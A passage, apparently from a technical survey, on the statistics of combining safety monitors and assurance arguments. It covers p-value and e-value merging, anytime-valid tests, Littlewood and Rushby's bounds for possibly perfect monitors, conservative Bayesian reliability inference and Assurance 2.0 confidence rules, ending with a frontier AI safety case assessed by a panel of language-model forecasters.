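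The rules also differ when a monitor is badly calibrated. Under Bonferroni, one faulty monitor that reports very small p-values can clear a mission on its own. The largest p-value remains valid if at least one monitor is sound, because it is never smaller than that monitor's p-value.

If the p-values are exchangeable, for instance because they come from one network trained several times with different random seeds, engineers can use a stronger rule from *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024). P-values from monitors with different designs would not usually be exchangeable. The rule averages the first p-value, the first two, the first three and so on, and doubles the lowest of these averages. In the order listed, the p-values in the first row would give 0.02.

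### Combining anomaly detectors

Developers of anomaly detectors use the same rules. *CODiT* (2022), a detector for time series, uses Fisher's method. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) uses Vovk and Wang's rules to merge p-values from several layers of a language model. Magesh and colleagues note that scores computed from the same input are highly dependent, which favours rules that allow for dependence.

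With these detectors, however, allowing for dependence reduces the number of alarms. Suppose four detectors each report a p-value of 0.02 for the hypothesis that conditions are normal, and the alarm sounds if the combined p-value is at most 0.05. Fisher's method, which assumes independence, gives 0.00012, so the alarm sounds. Bonferroni, which allows any dependence, gives 0.08, so it does not. Bonferroni limits the false-alarm rate however the detectors depend on each other, but it may miss more violations.

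A system that sounds the alarm whenever any of its detectors does will miss no more than the best detector alone, but it will raise more false alarms. *ReAP* (2026) combines two robot-failure monitors in this way, and notes that if each has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the pair has a rate of at most $2\alpha$. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) accepts an input only if three detectors, each set to reject 5% of normal inputs, all accept it. By the same reasoning, the three together may reject up to 15% of normal inputs.

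### Several assumptions that must all hold

If safety requires every assumption to hold, the null hypothesis is "at least one assumption is violated". The intersection-union test, which Berger introduced in 1982, rejects it only if every monitor rejects its own null hypothesis at level $\alpha$. Suppose assumption $j$ is violated. The system can clear the mission only if monitor $j$ wrongly clears it, so

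$$P(\text{all monitors clear} \mid V_j) \;\le\; P(\text{monitor } j \text{ clears} \mid V_j) \;\le\; \alpha.$$

This holds for any number of monitors under any dependence, without dividing $\alpha$ among them. *Familial inference* (2022) notes that the actual error is generally below $\alpha$. For example, if two assumptions are violated and their monitors each miss 5% of the time, independently, both miss 0.25% of the time. The error can reach $\alpha$ when only one assumption is violated, because the other monitors then have no violation to detect.

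The cost is unnecessary stops, because each additional monitor can halt a mission on which every assumption holds. Suppose each monitor's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 during violations and on 3 otherwise. If the monitors' errors are independent, the share of sound missions they stop is:

| Level of each monitor | One monitor | Six monitors |
|---|---|---|
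| 5% | 9% | 42% |
| 1% | 25% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 54% | 99% |

When the dependence between them is unknown, six monitors at the 5% level could stop from 9% to 53% of sound missions. They stop fewer when their false alarms coincide more often. To reduce these stops without missing more violations, engineers need monitors that better distinguish violations from sound missions.

Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, study a similar penalty. To refute a vendor's claim that at least one permitted setting of a classifier meets an error target, an auditor must show that every setting fails. The number of settings does not affect the test's validity. But if a setting can accept up to $K$ separate ranges of scores, the data the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $K$.

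When a system has several monitors for each of several assumptions, engineers can merge the p-values for each assumption and then require every merged p-value to be at most $\alpha$.

### E-values

An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$ when the null hypothesis is true (*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, 2026). A test at level 0.05 therefore rejects the null hypothesis when the e-value is at least 20. If the null hypothesis is that an assumption is violated, a monitor can compute an e-value by dividing the probability of its reading when the assumption holds by the probability when it is violated, provided both are known. A reading that is 30 times as likely when the assumption holds as when it is violated has an e-value of 30.

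Averaging is valid for e-values under any dependence, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values:

$$E\Big[\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k E_k\Big] = \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k E[E_k] \le 1.$$

Multiplying the monitors' e-values requires independence, or a guarantee that each e-value is valid given the earlier ones. Suppose a monitor's e-value is 20 on 5% of violations and 0 on the rest. The product of two copies is 400 on 5% of violations, but a valid e-value can reach 400 on at most 0.25% of them.

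Averaging is cautious because one large e-value can be diluted by the others. E-values of 60, 1, 1 and 1 average 15.75, which is below the threshold of 20, although the first monitor alone would have cleared the mission. Engineers can give more weight to a monitor they trust if they fix the weights in advance. According to *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026), the best rules for arbitrarily dependent e-values are weighted averages, which may put some weight on the constant 1. When several assumptions must all hold, the smallest e-value is valid for the same reason as the intersection-union test.

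### Tests that allow stopping at any time

A monitor usually takes many readings. If a vehicle keeps testing until one result clears it, the chance of a wrong clearance grows with each test. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, calculates that ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of at least one wrong rejection.

An e-process is a running score that remains a valid e-value whenever the user decides to stop. One way to build it is to start at 1 and multiply by a new factor after each observation, where each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything seen so far. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. Similarly, a gambler who starts with 1 dollar in a game with no advantage to the player has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching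 20 dollars.

The whole-system test by Bhardwaj and colleagues is an e-process that multiplies its score by $1 + \lambda(y - p_0)$ after each mission. It does not require independence between agents or missions. It also needs no measurements of individual agents, unlike the linear-programming certificate in the same preprint.

The test's null hypothesis limits the chance of success on each mission given the earlier results, because limiting only the overall average would not be enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a system that has a 50% chance of succeeding on every mission and otherwise fails on all of them. Its average chance of success is 0.5, but with $p_0 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, eight successes bring the score to 25.6. The system would therefore be certified half the time, instead of at most 5% of the time.

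The choice of $\lambda$ affects how quickly a good system earns the certificate. The preprint reports mean times to certification of between 14.6 and 403.9 missions, but these come from simulated systems with a success rate of exactly $p_0 = 0.8$, where every certificate is wrong. The last column gives approximate results for a system that succeeds on 90% of missions:

| $\lambda$ | Mean missions before a wrong certificate | Result for a 90% system |
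|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 403.9 | Certificate after about 260 missions |
| 0.625 | 84.0 | Certificate after about 80 missions |
| 1.2375 | 14.6 | Certificate in less than a third of cases |

The last setting is a poor choice despite looking fastest, because a single failure divides the score by 100. Engineers who don't know the best $\lambda$ can run several scores side by side and average them. The average of two equally weighted scores is always at least half the better one.

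*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an e-process to detect violations of a barrier certificate's condition. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and is not expected to rise as the system runs. If it starts at 0.1, the system stays safe with probability at least 0.9. The monitor's score grows when the function keeps rising, and an alarm sounds when the score gets large enough. The null hypothesis is that the certificate's condition holds, so the guarantee limits false alarms. The absence of an alarm may only mean that too little evidence has accumulated. In a test with a learned robot policy, adding the monitors and an automatic intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs, but this experimental result does not guarantee a detection rate.

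A test that permanently clears a system is also unsuitable for an assumption that can fail later. A monitor can instead test the assumption separately at each moment and sound an alarm whenever it cannot clear that moment. Repeated testing then adds false alarms but does not raise the miss rate, because the monitor misses a violation only if it wrongly clears the moment when the violation occurs.

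### From an error rate to a probability

None of these rules gives the probability that an assumption holds. A level of 0.05 means that the monitor clears at most 5% of violations, whereas a safety case may need the share of cleared missions that contain a violation. This share also depends on how common violations are. Suppose the monitor clears 5% of missions with a violation and 90% of the others:

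| Missions with a violation | Cleared missions with a violation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |

Unlike a calibrated monitor's probability, the level of a test stays correct when violations become more common, as long as they are of the same kind.

If assumption $i$ is violated with probability $v_i$, the probability that a mission contains a violation and an intersection-union test still clears it is at most $\alpha \sum v_i$, again under any dependence. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the version of this bound for a single warning system to set the level $\alpha$, dividing the acceptable probability of an unsafe run without a warning by the share of runs that become unsafe. With six assumptions that each fail on 1% of missions, keeping the bound at 0.1% requires a level of 1/60, and so at least 59 calibration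 runs with a violation of each assumption. If each assumption turns out to fail on 5% of missions, the bound for the same monitors rises to 0.5%.

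## Monitors that may be free of faults

Engineers need recorded violations to set up the tests in the previous section. If a monitor is simple enough, they can instead argue that it has no design faults and so never misses a violation. They cannot be certain of this, but they can give it a probability. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) proved that this probability can be used to bound the probability that a two-channel system fails, even if the channels do not fail independently.

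Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was a failure probability of at most 0.001 per demand (an occasion when the reactor has to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so people might credibly claim that it had no design faults.

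Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if no design fault will ever make it fail. A perfect channel may still break some detailed requirement, as long as this never causes a critical failure. Their definition excludes hardware failures, which a safety case has to account for separately.

### Deriving the bound

Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. If we assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, then

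$$P(\text{system fails}) \;\le\; P(A \text{ fails} \cap B \text{ imperfect}) \;=\; p_A\,p_B.$$

The equality holds because B's imperfection does not vary from one demand to the next, so knowing that B has a fault somewhere does not change the probability that A will fail on today's demand. Knowing that B had failed today would change that probability, because today's demand would then probably be a difficult one. This is why Littlewood and Miller's covariance term is needed for two fallible channels but not when one channel may be perfect.

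For two channels that can both fail, Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, use the assessor's probability that the dependence is no worse than independence. The table compares the three kinds of knowledge when A fails on 0.1% of demands:

| What engineers know about B | Highest probability that the system fails |
|---|---|
| B fails on 1% of demands | 0.001 |
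| The same, and they are 90% sure that the dependence is no worse than independence | 0.00011 |
| B is imperfect with probability 1% | 0.00001 |

The last row requires a much stronger claim than the first. A channel that is imperfect with probability 0.01 fails on at most 1% of demands on average, but the reverse doesn't follow, because a channel known to fail on 1% of demands is certainly imperfect. Its $p_B$ is therefore 1, and the bound returns to 0.001.

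The stronger claim can greatly lower the bound on the probability of a missed violation. In the earlier example, a violation had probability 0.01 and a monitor failure had probability 0.05, and the monitor was not guaranteed to reduce the risk. If 0.05 is instead the probability that the monitor is imperfect, a missed violation has probability at most 0.0005, the same as under independence.

The bound is an average over all the monitors that a development process might produce. With $p_A = 0.001$ and $p_B = 0.01$, 99% of these monitors never fail, and the rest may fail whenever A does. If failures occurred independently with probability 0.00001 per demand, at least one would be almost certain in a million demands. With a possibly perfect monitor, the system has at least a 99% chance of handling the same million demands without a failure. But if the monitor has a fault, every vehicle that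 runs the same software has it too.

### When one mistake affects both beliefs

The bound treats $p_A$ and $p_B$ as known. An assessor has only beliefs about them, and the probability of system failure depends on the average of their product, $E[p_A p_B]$. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the developers of both channels misunderstood the requirements:

| Requirements | Probability | A fails | B is imperfect | Product |
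|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.009 | 0.0000081 |
| Misunderstood | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.000108 |

The averages for A and B are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average product is eleven times the product of the averages, 0.00001. If the assessor states only the two averages, $E[p_A p_B]$ could be as high as 0.001, so dependence between beliefs can eliminate the bound's entire benefit.

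Littlewood and Rushby argue that such dependence can come only from something the channels share, such as a sensor or an interpretation of the requirements. They rule out difficult demands as a source, because a failure of A on such a demand does not weaken a proof that covers every demand. However, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) note in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that a failure of A may suggest that the whole problem is hard, and so lower an assessor's confidence in B. This seems right for confidence based on the quality of the development process, but less so for confidence based on a machine-checked proof.

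To allow for shared faults, Littlewood and Rushby give them a probability $C$ and assume that they always make the system fail:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \;\le\; C + (1-C)\,P_A^*\,P_B^*.$$

$P_A^*$ and $P_B^*$ are the assessor's average values for $p_A$ and $p_B$ when there is no shared fault. With $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A^* = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B^* = 10^{-2}$, the system fails with probability at most about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Lowering both $P_A^*$ and $P_B^*$ to $10^{-4}$ would cut their product to $10^{-8}$, but the bound would stay just above $10^{-5}$ because $C$ would not change.

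Their value for $C$ has little evidence behind it. They consider $10^{-7}$ plausible, but choose $10^{-5}$ because British assessors commonly refuse to accept claims below about $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$. That limit is not evidence of how often developers misunderstand requirements. The formula can also be very cautious, because it assumes that A always fails after a misunderstanding. In the example above, $C$ would be 0.001 and the bound about 0.00101, nine times the actual average.

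Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) avoid estimating $C$ in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. If an assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-5}$ and 95% confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-2}$, the two doubts add up to at most 10%. The assessor can therefore be at least 90% confident that both are true, in which case the system's failure probability is below $10^{-7}$. This holds for any dependence between the two beliefs.

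However, the same two statements limit the average failure probability only to about 0.05. They don't restrict the remaining cases, so the two 5% doubts might coincide and the system might then fail on every demand. An assessor can greatly lower this limit by ruling out extreme values. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the assessor is certain that $p_A$ is below $10^{-3}$ and $p_B$ below $10^{-1}$. With a slightly weaker notion of perfection, explained below, the limit on the average falls to about $5.2 \times 10^{-6}$.

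### Monitored systems and unnecessary interventions

At Sizewell B, either channel can shut down the reactor. In the monitored systems that Littlewood and Rushby analyse next, one channel does all the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm if that channel breaks a safety requirement. If violations occur at rate $F_A$ and the monitor is imperfect at detecting them with probability $P_{B1}$,

$$\text{rate of missed violations} \;\le\; M_1 + F_A\,P_{B1}.$$

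$M_1$ is the rate of missed violations due to anything the two channels share. Littlewood and Rushby expect good design to keep it small, but this would be hard if the monitor reads the same sonar as the system it checks. As in the beta-factor model, if a shared sonar fault causes 10% of violations, even a monitor with a perfect program can cut the risk by at most a factor of ten.

The monitor may also intervene when nothing is wrong:

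$$\text{rate of unnecessary interventions} \;\le\; M_2 + F_{B2}\,P_{B2}.$$

$P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause false alarms, $F_{B2}$ is the rate of false alarms if it does, and $M_2$ covers shared mechanisms. Multiplying each rate by the harm per event and adding the results gives an upper limit on the total risk.

Suppose a system violates its requirement once in ten million hours. Its monitor has a probability of 0.001 of having a fault that makes it miss violations, and the same probability of having a fault that makes it raise a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. If the system and monitor share no causes of failure, missed violations occur at most once in ten billion hours, but unnecessary interventions may occur once in a million hours, ten times as often as violations. If an unnecessary intervention does more than a tenth of the harm of a violation,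 installing the monitor may increase the total risk.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a case in which the harm was nearly catastrophic. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. As its designers had specified, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset the system that carried the data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main instruments for a while.

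Avoiding false alarms can also be dangerous. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks still held plenty. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its output unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. This would give an earlier warning and probably few false alarms. They also recommend taking the monitored conditions from the safety case, because software often meets its detailed requirements even when the system is unsafe.

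### Whether a learned monitor can be perfect

On Flight 903, the program may have been perfect while the rule it applied was wrong. Littlewood and Rushby say that "perfect" is the wrong word for how well a rule matches the event it should detect, because a rule works better in some situations than in others. Engineers have to measure this match as a failure rate, which brings back the problem that some situations are harder than others.

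Most learned monitors have no exact specification that they could be proved to meet. For example, a neural network might judge from sonar images whether the distance error is too large. There is no exact definition of the images on which it should raise an alarm, so engineers cannot prove it correct, and its developers expect it to misjudge some images. Its probability of imperfection is therefore practically 1, and engineers can claim no credit for it under the bound.

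Compare a small program that raises an alarm if two distance readings differ by more than two metres. Engineers can write this condition as a formula, and existing tools can generate a monitor from it that is provably correct. The proof does not show that the condition detects every violation, since silt might shift both readings by the same amount. If the readings still agree in a share $r$ of violations, then

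$$P(\text{missed violation}) \;\le\; v\,(r + p_B).$$

With $v = 0.01$, $r = 0.05$ and $p_B = 0.001$, this is 0.00051, of which the program's possible faults contribute only 0.00001. The remaining 0.0005 depends on $r$, the miss rate during violations, which cannot be determined from a proof about the program.

A learned monitor could still be possibly perfect if its whole task had an exact definition. Engineers can verify some small networks, as Ivanov and colleagues did with their car's controllers. But if a task is that easy to define, an ordinary program can often do it.

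*Safe AI* (2022) instead treats the perception unit as faulty and the rest of the system as possibly perfect. It also assumes that only perception can cause a failure, which requires the other parts to be actually perfect. A safety case would have to add the doubt about whether they are.

### Quasi-perfect channels

Tests alone cannot establish perfection, because a program that fails once in a billion demands will pass almost any test campaign. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure probability is at most some small number $\varepsilon$. If $p_B$ is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

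$$P(\text{system fails}) \;\le\; \varepsilon(1 - p_B) + p_A\,p_B.$$

The new term accounts for the rare failures of a quasi-perfect B, under the assumption that A fails at the same time. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ recovers Littlewood and Rushby's bound.

Zhao and colleagues consider a reactor with about two demands a year for 50 years. A channel with a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ has a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands, so for this reactor it is nearly as good as a perfect one. But with $p_A = 0.001$ and $p_B = 0.01$, it raises the formula's bound from 0.00001 to 0.00011, and almost all of this comes from $\varepsilon$.

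### Conservative Bayesian inference

To learn from tests, an assessor needs a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins. Few assessors could defend a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that they can defend. It uses the prior that leads to the least favourable conclusion among all those that fit these beliefs, so the assessor's true prior cannot lead to a worse conclusion.

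Zhao and colleagues give an example with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. In it, at least 22.22% of the programs that B's development process might produce are perfect, and at most 7.407% fail on more than 0.1368% of demands. They based these figures loosely on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which 6 of the 27 versions never failed.

The chosen program then passes $n$ tests. In the least favourable case, the programs that are not quasi-perfect are as hard to detect as possible. The worst 7.407% therefore fail on exactly 0.1368% of demands, and the remaining 70.37% have failure probabilities just above $10^{-6}$. The weight of programs that are not quasi-perfect but pass every test is

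$$B_n = 0.7037\,(1 - 10^{-6})^n + 0.0741\,(1 - 0.001368)^n.$$

Perfect programs always pass, so Bayes' theorem gives

$$p_B \;\le\; \frac{B_n}{0.2222 + B_n}.$$

After 100,000 tests, programs with the higher failure rate have practically no chance of having survived, while the others survive with probability 0.905. $B_n$ is then 0.637, and $p_B$ is at most $0.637/0.859 = 0.741$. The table also shows the results for pure perfection, and the system bounds if A fails with probability at most $10^{-4}$:

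| Tests without a failure | B is not perfect | B is not quasi-perfect | System bound, perfection | System bound, quasi-perfection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.765 | 0.765 | $7.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 100,000 | 0.760 | 0.741 | $7.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 10,000,000 | 0.760 | 0.00014 | $7.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |

For pure perfection, the least favourable prior gives 70.37% of programs a failure rate so close to zero that no test will find it, so the probability of imperfection stays at 0.760. The system bounds hold with at least 85% confidence, because the limit on A's failure probability and the two percentages for B are each subject to 5% doubt.

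Channel A contributes little to the large improvement in the last row. By the formula Srivastava uses, about three million clean tests show with 95% confidence that B alone fails with probability at most $10^{-6}$. Strong evidence gathered before the tests is more useful. If at least 90% of the programs are perfect, 1,000 clean tests are enough for a system bound of $5.7 \times 10^{-6}$. Such evidence could come from verification. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues look for it in the operating record of similar earlier systems.

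A reviewer of the quasi-perfection paper doubted that assessors who could not defend a full prior would be more willing to defend a few points on it, since a mistake would have the same consequences. Zhao and colleagues reply that defending a few points is still considerably easier, and that an assessor who cannot do so should not make the claim.

### The worst prior depends on the claim

Earlier work solved only special cases of this problem. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) find the least favourable prior when the assessor gives probabilities for any number of ranges of the failure rate. This prior gives the lowest probability that the software will handle its next $m$ demands without failure. Their solution also covers tests in which the software sometimes failed.

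They stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a monitor is perfect and has no view about the other 10%, and the monitor passes 1,000 tests. For the claim that its failure probability is at most 0.00001, the least favourable prior assigns the other 10% to a failure probability just above 0.00001. A monitor that fails so rarely would almost always pass the tests, so confidence in the claim stays at about 90%.

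A failure probability of 0.00001 would have little effect on the claim that the monitor will handle the next 1,000 demands. A very high one is unlikely because the monitor passed its tests. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, the least favourable value is about 0.00072, at which a monitor passes the tests about half the time. With this value as the worst case, the probability of handling the next 1,000 demands is at least 97.4%. An assessor who used one cautious prior for both claims would overstate the confidence in at least one of them.

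### Tests that are not independent

These calculations assume that each test result is independent of the others. This may be false if one test leaves the software in a state that affects the next, or if similar inputs arrive in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two quantities: the failure probability $x$, and the probability $\lambda$ that one failure immediately follows another. The probability of passing $n$ tests is

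$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda = x$, the tests are independent and this reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda = 1$, every result is the same as the first, so $n$ clean tests provide no more evidence than one. For software that fails on 0.1% of demands, the chance of passing 10,000 tests rises quickly with $\lambda$:

| Probability that a failure follows a failure | Probability of passing all 10,000 tests |
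|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.999 |

The assessor does not have to know $\lambda$. Salako and Zhao ask for a prior for $x$ and the probabilities that successive results are positively or negatively dependent, and find the least favourable joint prior. Where this lowers confidence, the joint prior completely clusters the failures of unreliable software, so that the software usually passes, and spreads out the failures of reliable software, so that it passes less often. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

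Clean tests can reduce confidence, as they did in Littlewood and Wright's network. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the software fails on 0.01% of demands and that its tests are independent. The assessor gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the software fails on 1% of demands, with all its failures in one cluster. After 10,000 clean tests, confidence in the first possibility falls slightly to 97%. After 100,000, it is only 0.5%, because independent tests would almost certainly have produced a failure by then.

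*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this reversal cannot happen if the software may be perfect, because perfection also explains a long clean record. If the software is perfect with probability $\theta$ and its test results are positively dependent with probability $\phi$, the conservative confidence that its failure probability is below $b$ approaches

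$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-b)\,\phi}.$$

With $\theta = 0.5$, $\phi = 0.01$ and $b = 10^{-4}$, the limit is 98%. More tests without failures cannot raise it, because perfect software and software whose failures all cluster would both keep passing. To exceed the limit, the assessor needs another kind of evidence, such as a proof or a reason to believe that each test starts afresh.

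## Confidence rules that follow the shape of the argument

A safety case that relies on a possibly perfect monitor still has to combine that claim with many others. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases, at first offered two rules for doing this. One multiplies the confidences in a claim's supports, and the other, the sum of doubts, adds the doubts about them. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use.

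Under both rules, every extra subclaim lowers the confidence, so a thorough argument in many small steps can score lower than a sketchy one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculated the effect for a seven-element fragment of an argument. Under either rule, an assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each element to reach 95% confidence in the fragment's main claim.

The two rules also don't account for why a claim has several supports. A developer might add static analysis, which examines a program without running it, because testing alone left some doubt. Both rules would then lower confidence in the claim, even though the developer has more evidence.

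### Four kinds of argument step

The new method starts from what Bloomfield and Rushby call concerns, which are scenarios in which the parent claim is false. Each subclaim eliminates some of these scenarios, and the confidence in the parent depends on how many they eliminate between them, weighted by probability. For two subclaims,

$$\text{conf(parent)} = \text{conf}(A) + \text{conf}(B) - \text{conf}(A \cap B).$$

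The last term covers the concerns that both subclaims eliminate. It is a joint probability, and the assessor chooses a rule for it based on how the argument works.

In a diversity case, different methods support the same claim. For example, testing and static analysis might both show that a program contains no unreachable code. If the two methods eliminate concerns independently, we can multiply their doubts. Confidences of 95% and 90% leave a doubt of $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. The independence assumption matters more when confidence in the subclaims is low. Two subclaims at 49% give 74% under this rule, but without independence the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

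In a partitioned case, each subclaim covers a hazard, component or operating condition that doesn't overlap with the others. The parent's confidence is the average of the subclaims' confidences, weighted by how much of the risk each one covers. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone, and 10% from everything else, including both together. If the confidences are 90%, 95% and 80%, the parent's confidence is 90.5%.

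In a containment case, one subclaim eliminates every concern that the other does, and more. The weaker subclaim then adds nothing, so the parent claim has the same confidence as the stronger one. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments in themselves, but they point out that this rule gives a conservative value when nobody can justify independence.

In a cumulative case, each step depends on the success of the steps before it. Confidence in the parent is then a product of conditional probabilities, like the one for the care robot's three layers.

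Bloomfield and Rushby apply all the rules, old and new, to three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| Rule | What it assumes | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All are required, dependence unknown | 0.55 |
| Product | All are required, independent | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | All are required in sequence, with conditional confidences of 0.89 and 0.95 for the second and third | 0.761 |
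| Partitioned, equal weights | Each covers a third of the concerns | 0.85 |
| Partitioned, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Each covers its own share | 0.865 |
| Containment | The strongest covers everything the others do | 0.90 |
| Diversity | Each supports the whole claim, independently | 0.997 |

The doubt at the top of the table is 150 times the doubt at the bottom. Most of this spread comes from the structure of the argument, not from dependence. If the parent is true only when all three subclaims are true, the Fréchet bounds put its probability between 0.55 and 0.80. If any one subclaim is enough to make it true, its probability is at least 0.90. An assessor therefore has to decide which structure applies before choosing an assumption about dependence.

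### When the parent needs every subclaim

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the subclaims as a conjunction when checking the logic, because every subclaim has to be true, and as a union when calculating confidence. The union works for testing and static analysis, since either could show on its own that the program has no unreachable code, but it overstates confidence when the parent claim cannot be true without every subclaim.

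In the example with two hazards, the average of 90.5% is a sensible estimate of the chance that the system will handle the next hazardous event, because that event belongs to only one of the three groups. But if the parent claim is that the developers have dealt with every hazard, its probability cannot exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest group. An average is never below its smallest member, so it is always at least as high as the maximum possible probability of the conjunction.

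In Bloomfield and Rushby's argument for software testing, three subclaims support the claim that the software is correct: the tests passed (97%), the test oracle is correct (92%) and the specification is correct (99%). They average these to get 96%, but the argument works only if all three are true. The probability of that is at most 92%, and the sum of doubts gives 88%. They acknowledge that the average ignores how the subclaims depend on one another, and use the example to introduce the Bayesian network described earlier.

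### The doubt before any evidence

Multiplying doubts requires more than independence. At the bottom of the argument, Bloomfield and Rushby set the confidence in a claim to its probability given the evidence. This probability includes the assessor's confidence before seeing the evidence, which the diversity rule can count twice.

Suppose an assessor is 80% sure from the start that a program has no unreachable code. Testing alone would raise this to 95%, and static analysis alone would raise it to 90%. Testing therefore eliminates three quarters of the original doubt of 0.20, and static analysis eliminates half. If they do so independently, the doubt that remains is

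$$0.20 \times 0.25 \times 0.50 = 0.025.$$

Multiplying the two final doubts instead gives 0.005, which is five times too low. Bloomfield and Rushby ask assessors to check how well each piece of evidence separates true claims from false ones. That check would exclude evidence that adds nothing, but both methods in this example would pass it. To avoid the error, the assessor has to record the initial doubt and multiply the shares of it that remain after each method.

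### The sideclaim that records independence

In Assurance 2.0, the independence assumption goes into a sideclaim, where reviewers can see it and challenge it. In the diversity example, the sideclaim states that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent. Its confidence multiplies the result:

$$\text{conf(parent)} = \text{conf(combined subclaims)} \times \text{conf(sideclaim)}.$$

With 90% confidence in the sideclaim, Bloomfield and Rushby get $0.995 \times 0.90$, or about 0.895. This is lower than the 0.95 from testing alone, so diversity reduces confidence here, although they comment only that it adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. With these figures, adding static analysis improves the result only if the assessor is more than 95.5% sure of the sideclaim.

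The result is too low because multiplying by 0.90 gives the parent no confidence at all in the 10% of cases where the sideclaim is false. That is right for a condition on which the whole step rests. For example, test coverage measured on the source code may say nothing about the program that actually runs. But if two methods turn out to be dependent, each still supports the claim, and the assessor can fall back on the containment rule:

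$$0.90 \times 0.995 + 0.10 \times 0.95 = 0.9905.$$

This calculation uses only Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, but they do not make it themselves. It assumes that all the doubt in the sideclaim concerns independence. If two of the ten percentage points of doubt concern whether the methods can detect unreachable code, the result is 0.97. Splitting the sideclaim into two would separate these doubts.

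The calculation also assumes that testing is as trustworthy without independence as with it. A shared fault could break this assumption. For example, if both tools use the same wrong list of a program's entry points, their errors are dependent and each tool is less reliable than usual. In the worst case, all the doubt about testing lies in the cases without independence, and the combined confidence is only 0.95. This is still higher than 0.895, and the 0.95 figure holds under any dependence as long as testing alone would be enough to support the claim.

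### A frontier AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied the older version of Assurance 2.0 to a published template that AI developers can use to argue that a system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The researchers, from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, checked the argument's logic and looked for defeaters, which are doubts that could overturn part of it. They then estimated probabilities and carried them up the argument tree.

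To estimate how likely each defeater was to hold, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give forecasts over several rounds and see one another's answers between rounds. Their experts were 50 instances of one language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 roles. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's forecasts were better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. The panel estimated a probability of 62% to 73% for seven of the template's eight defeaters, and 19% for the eighth.

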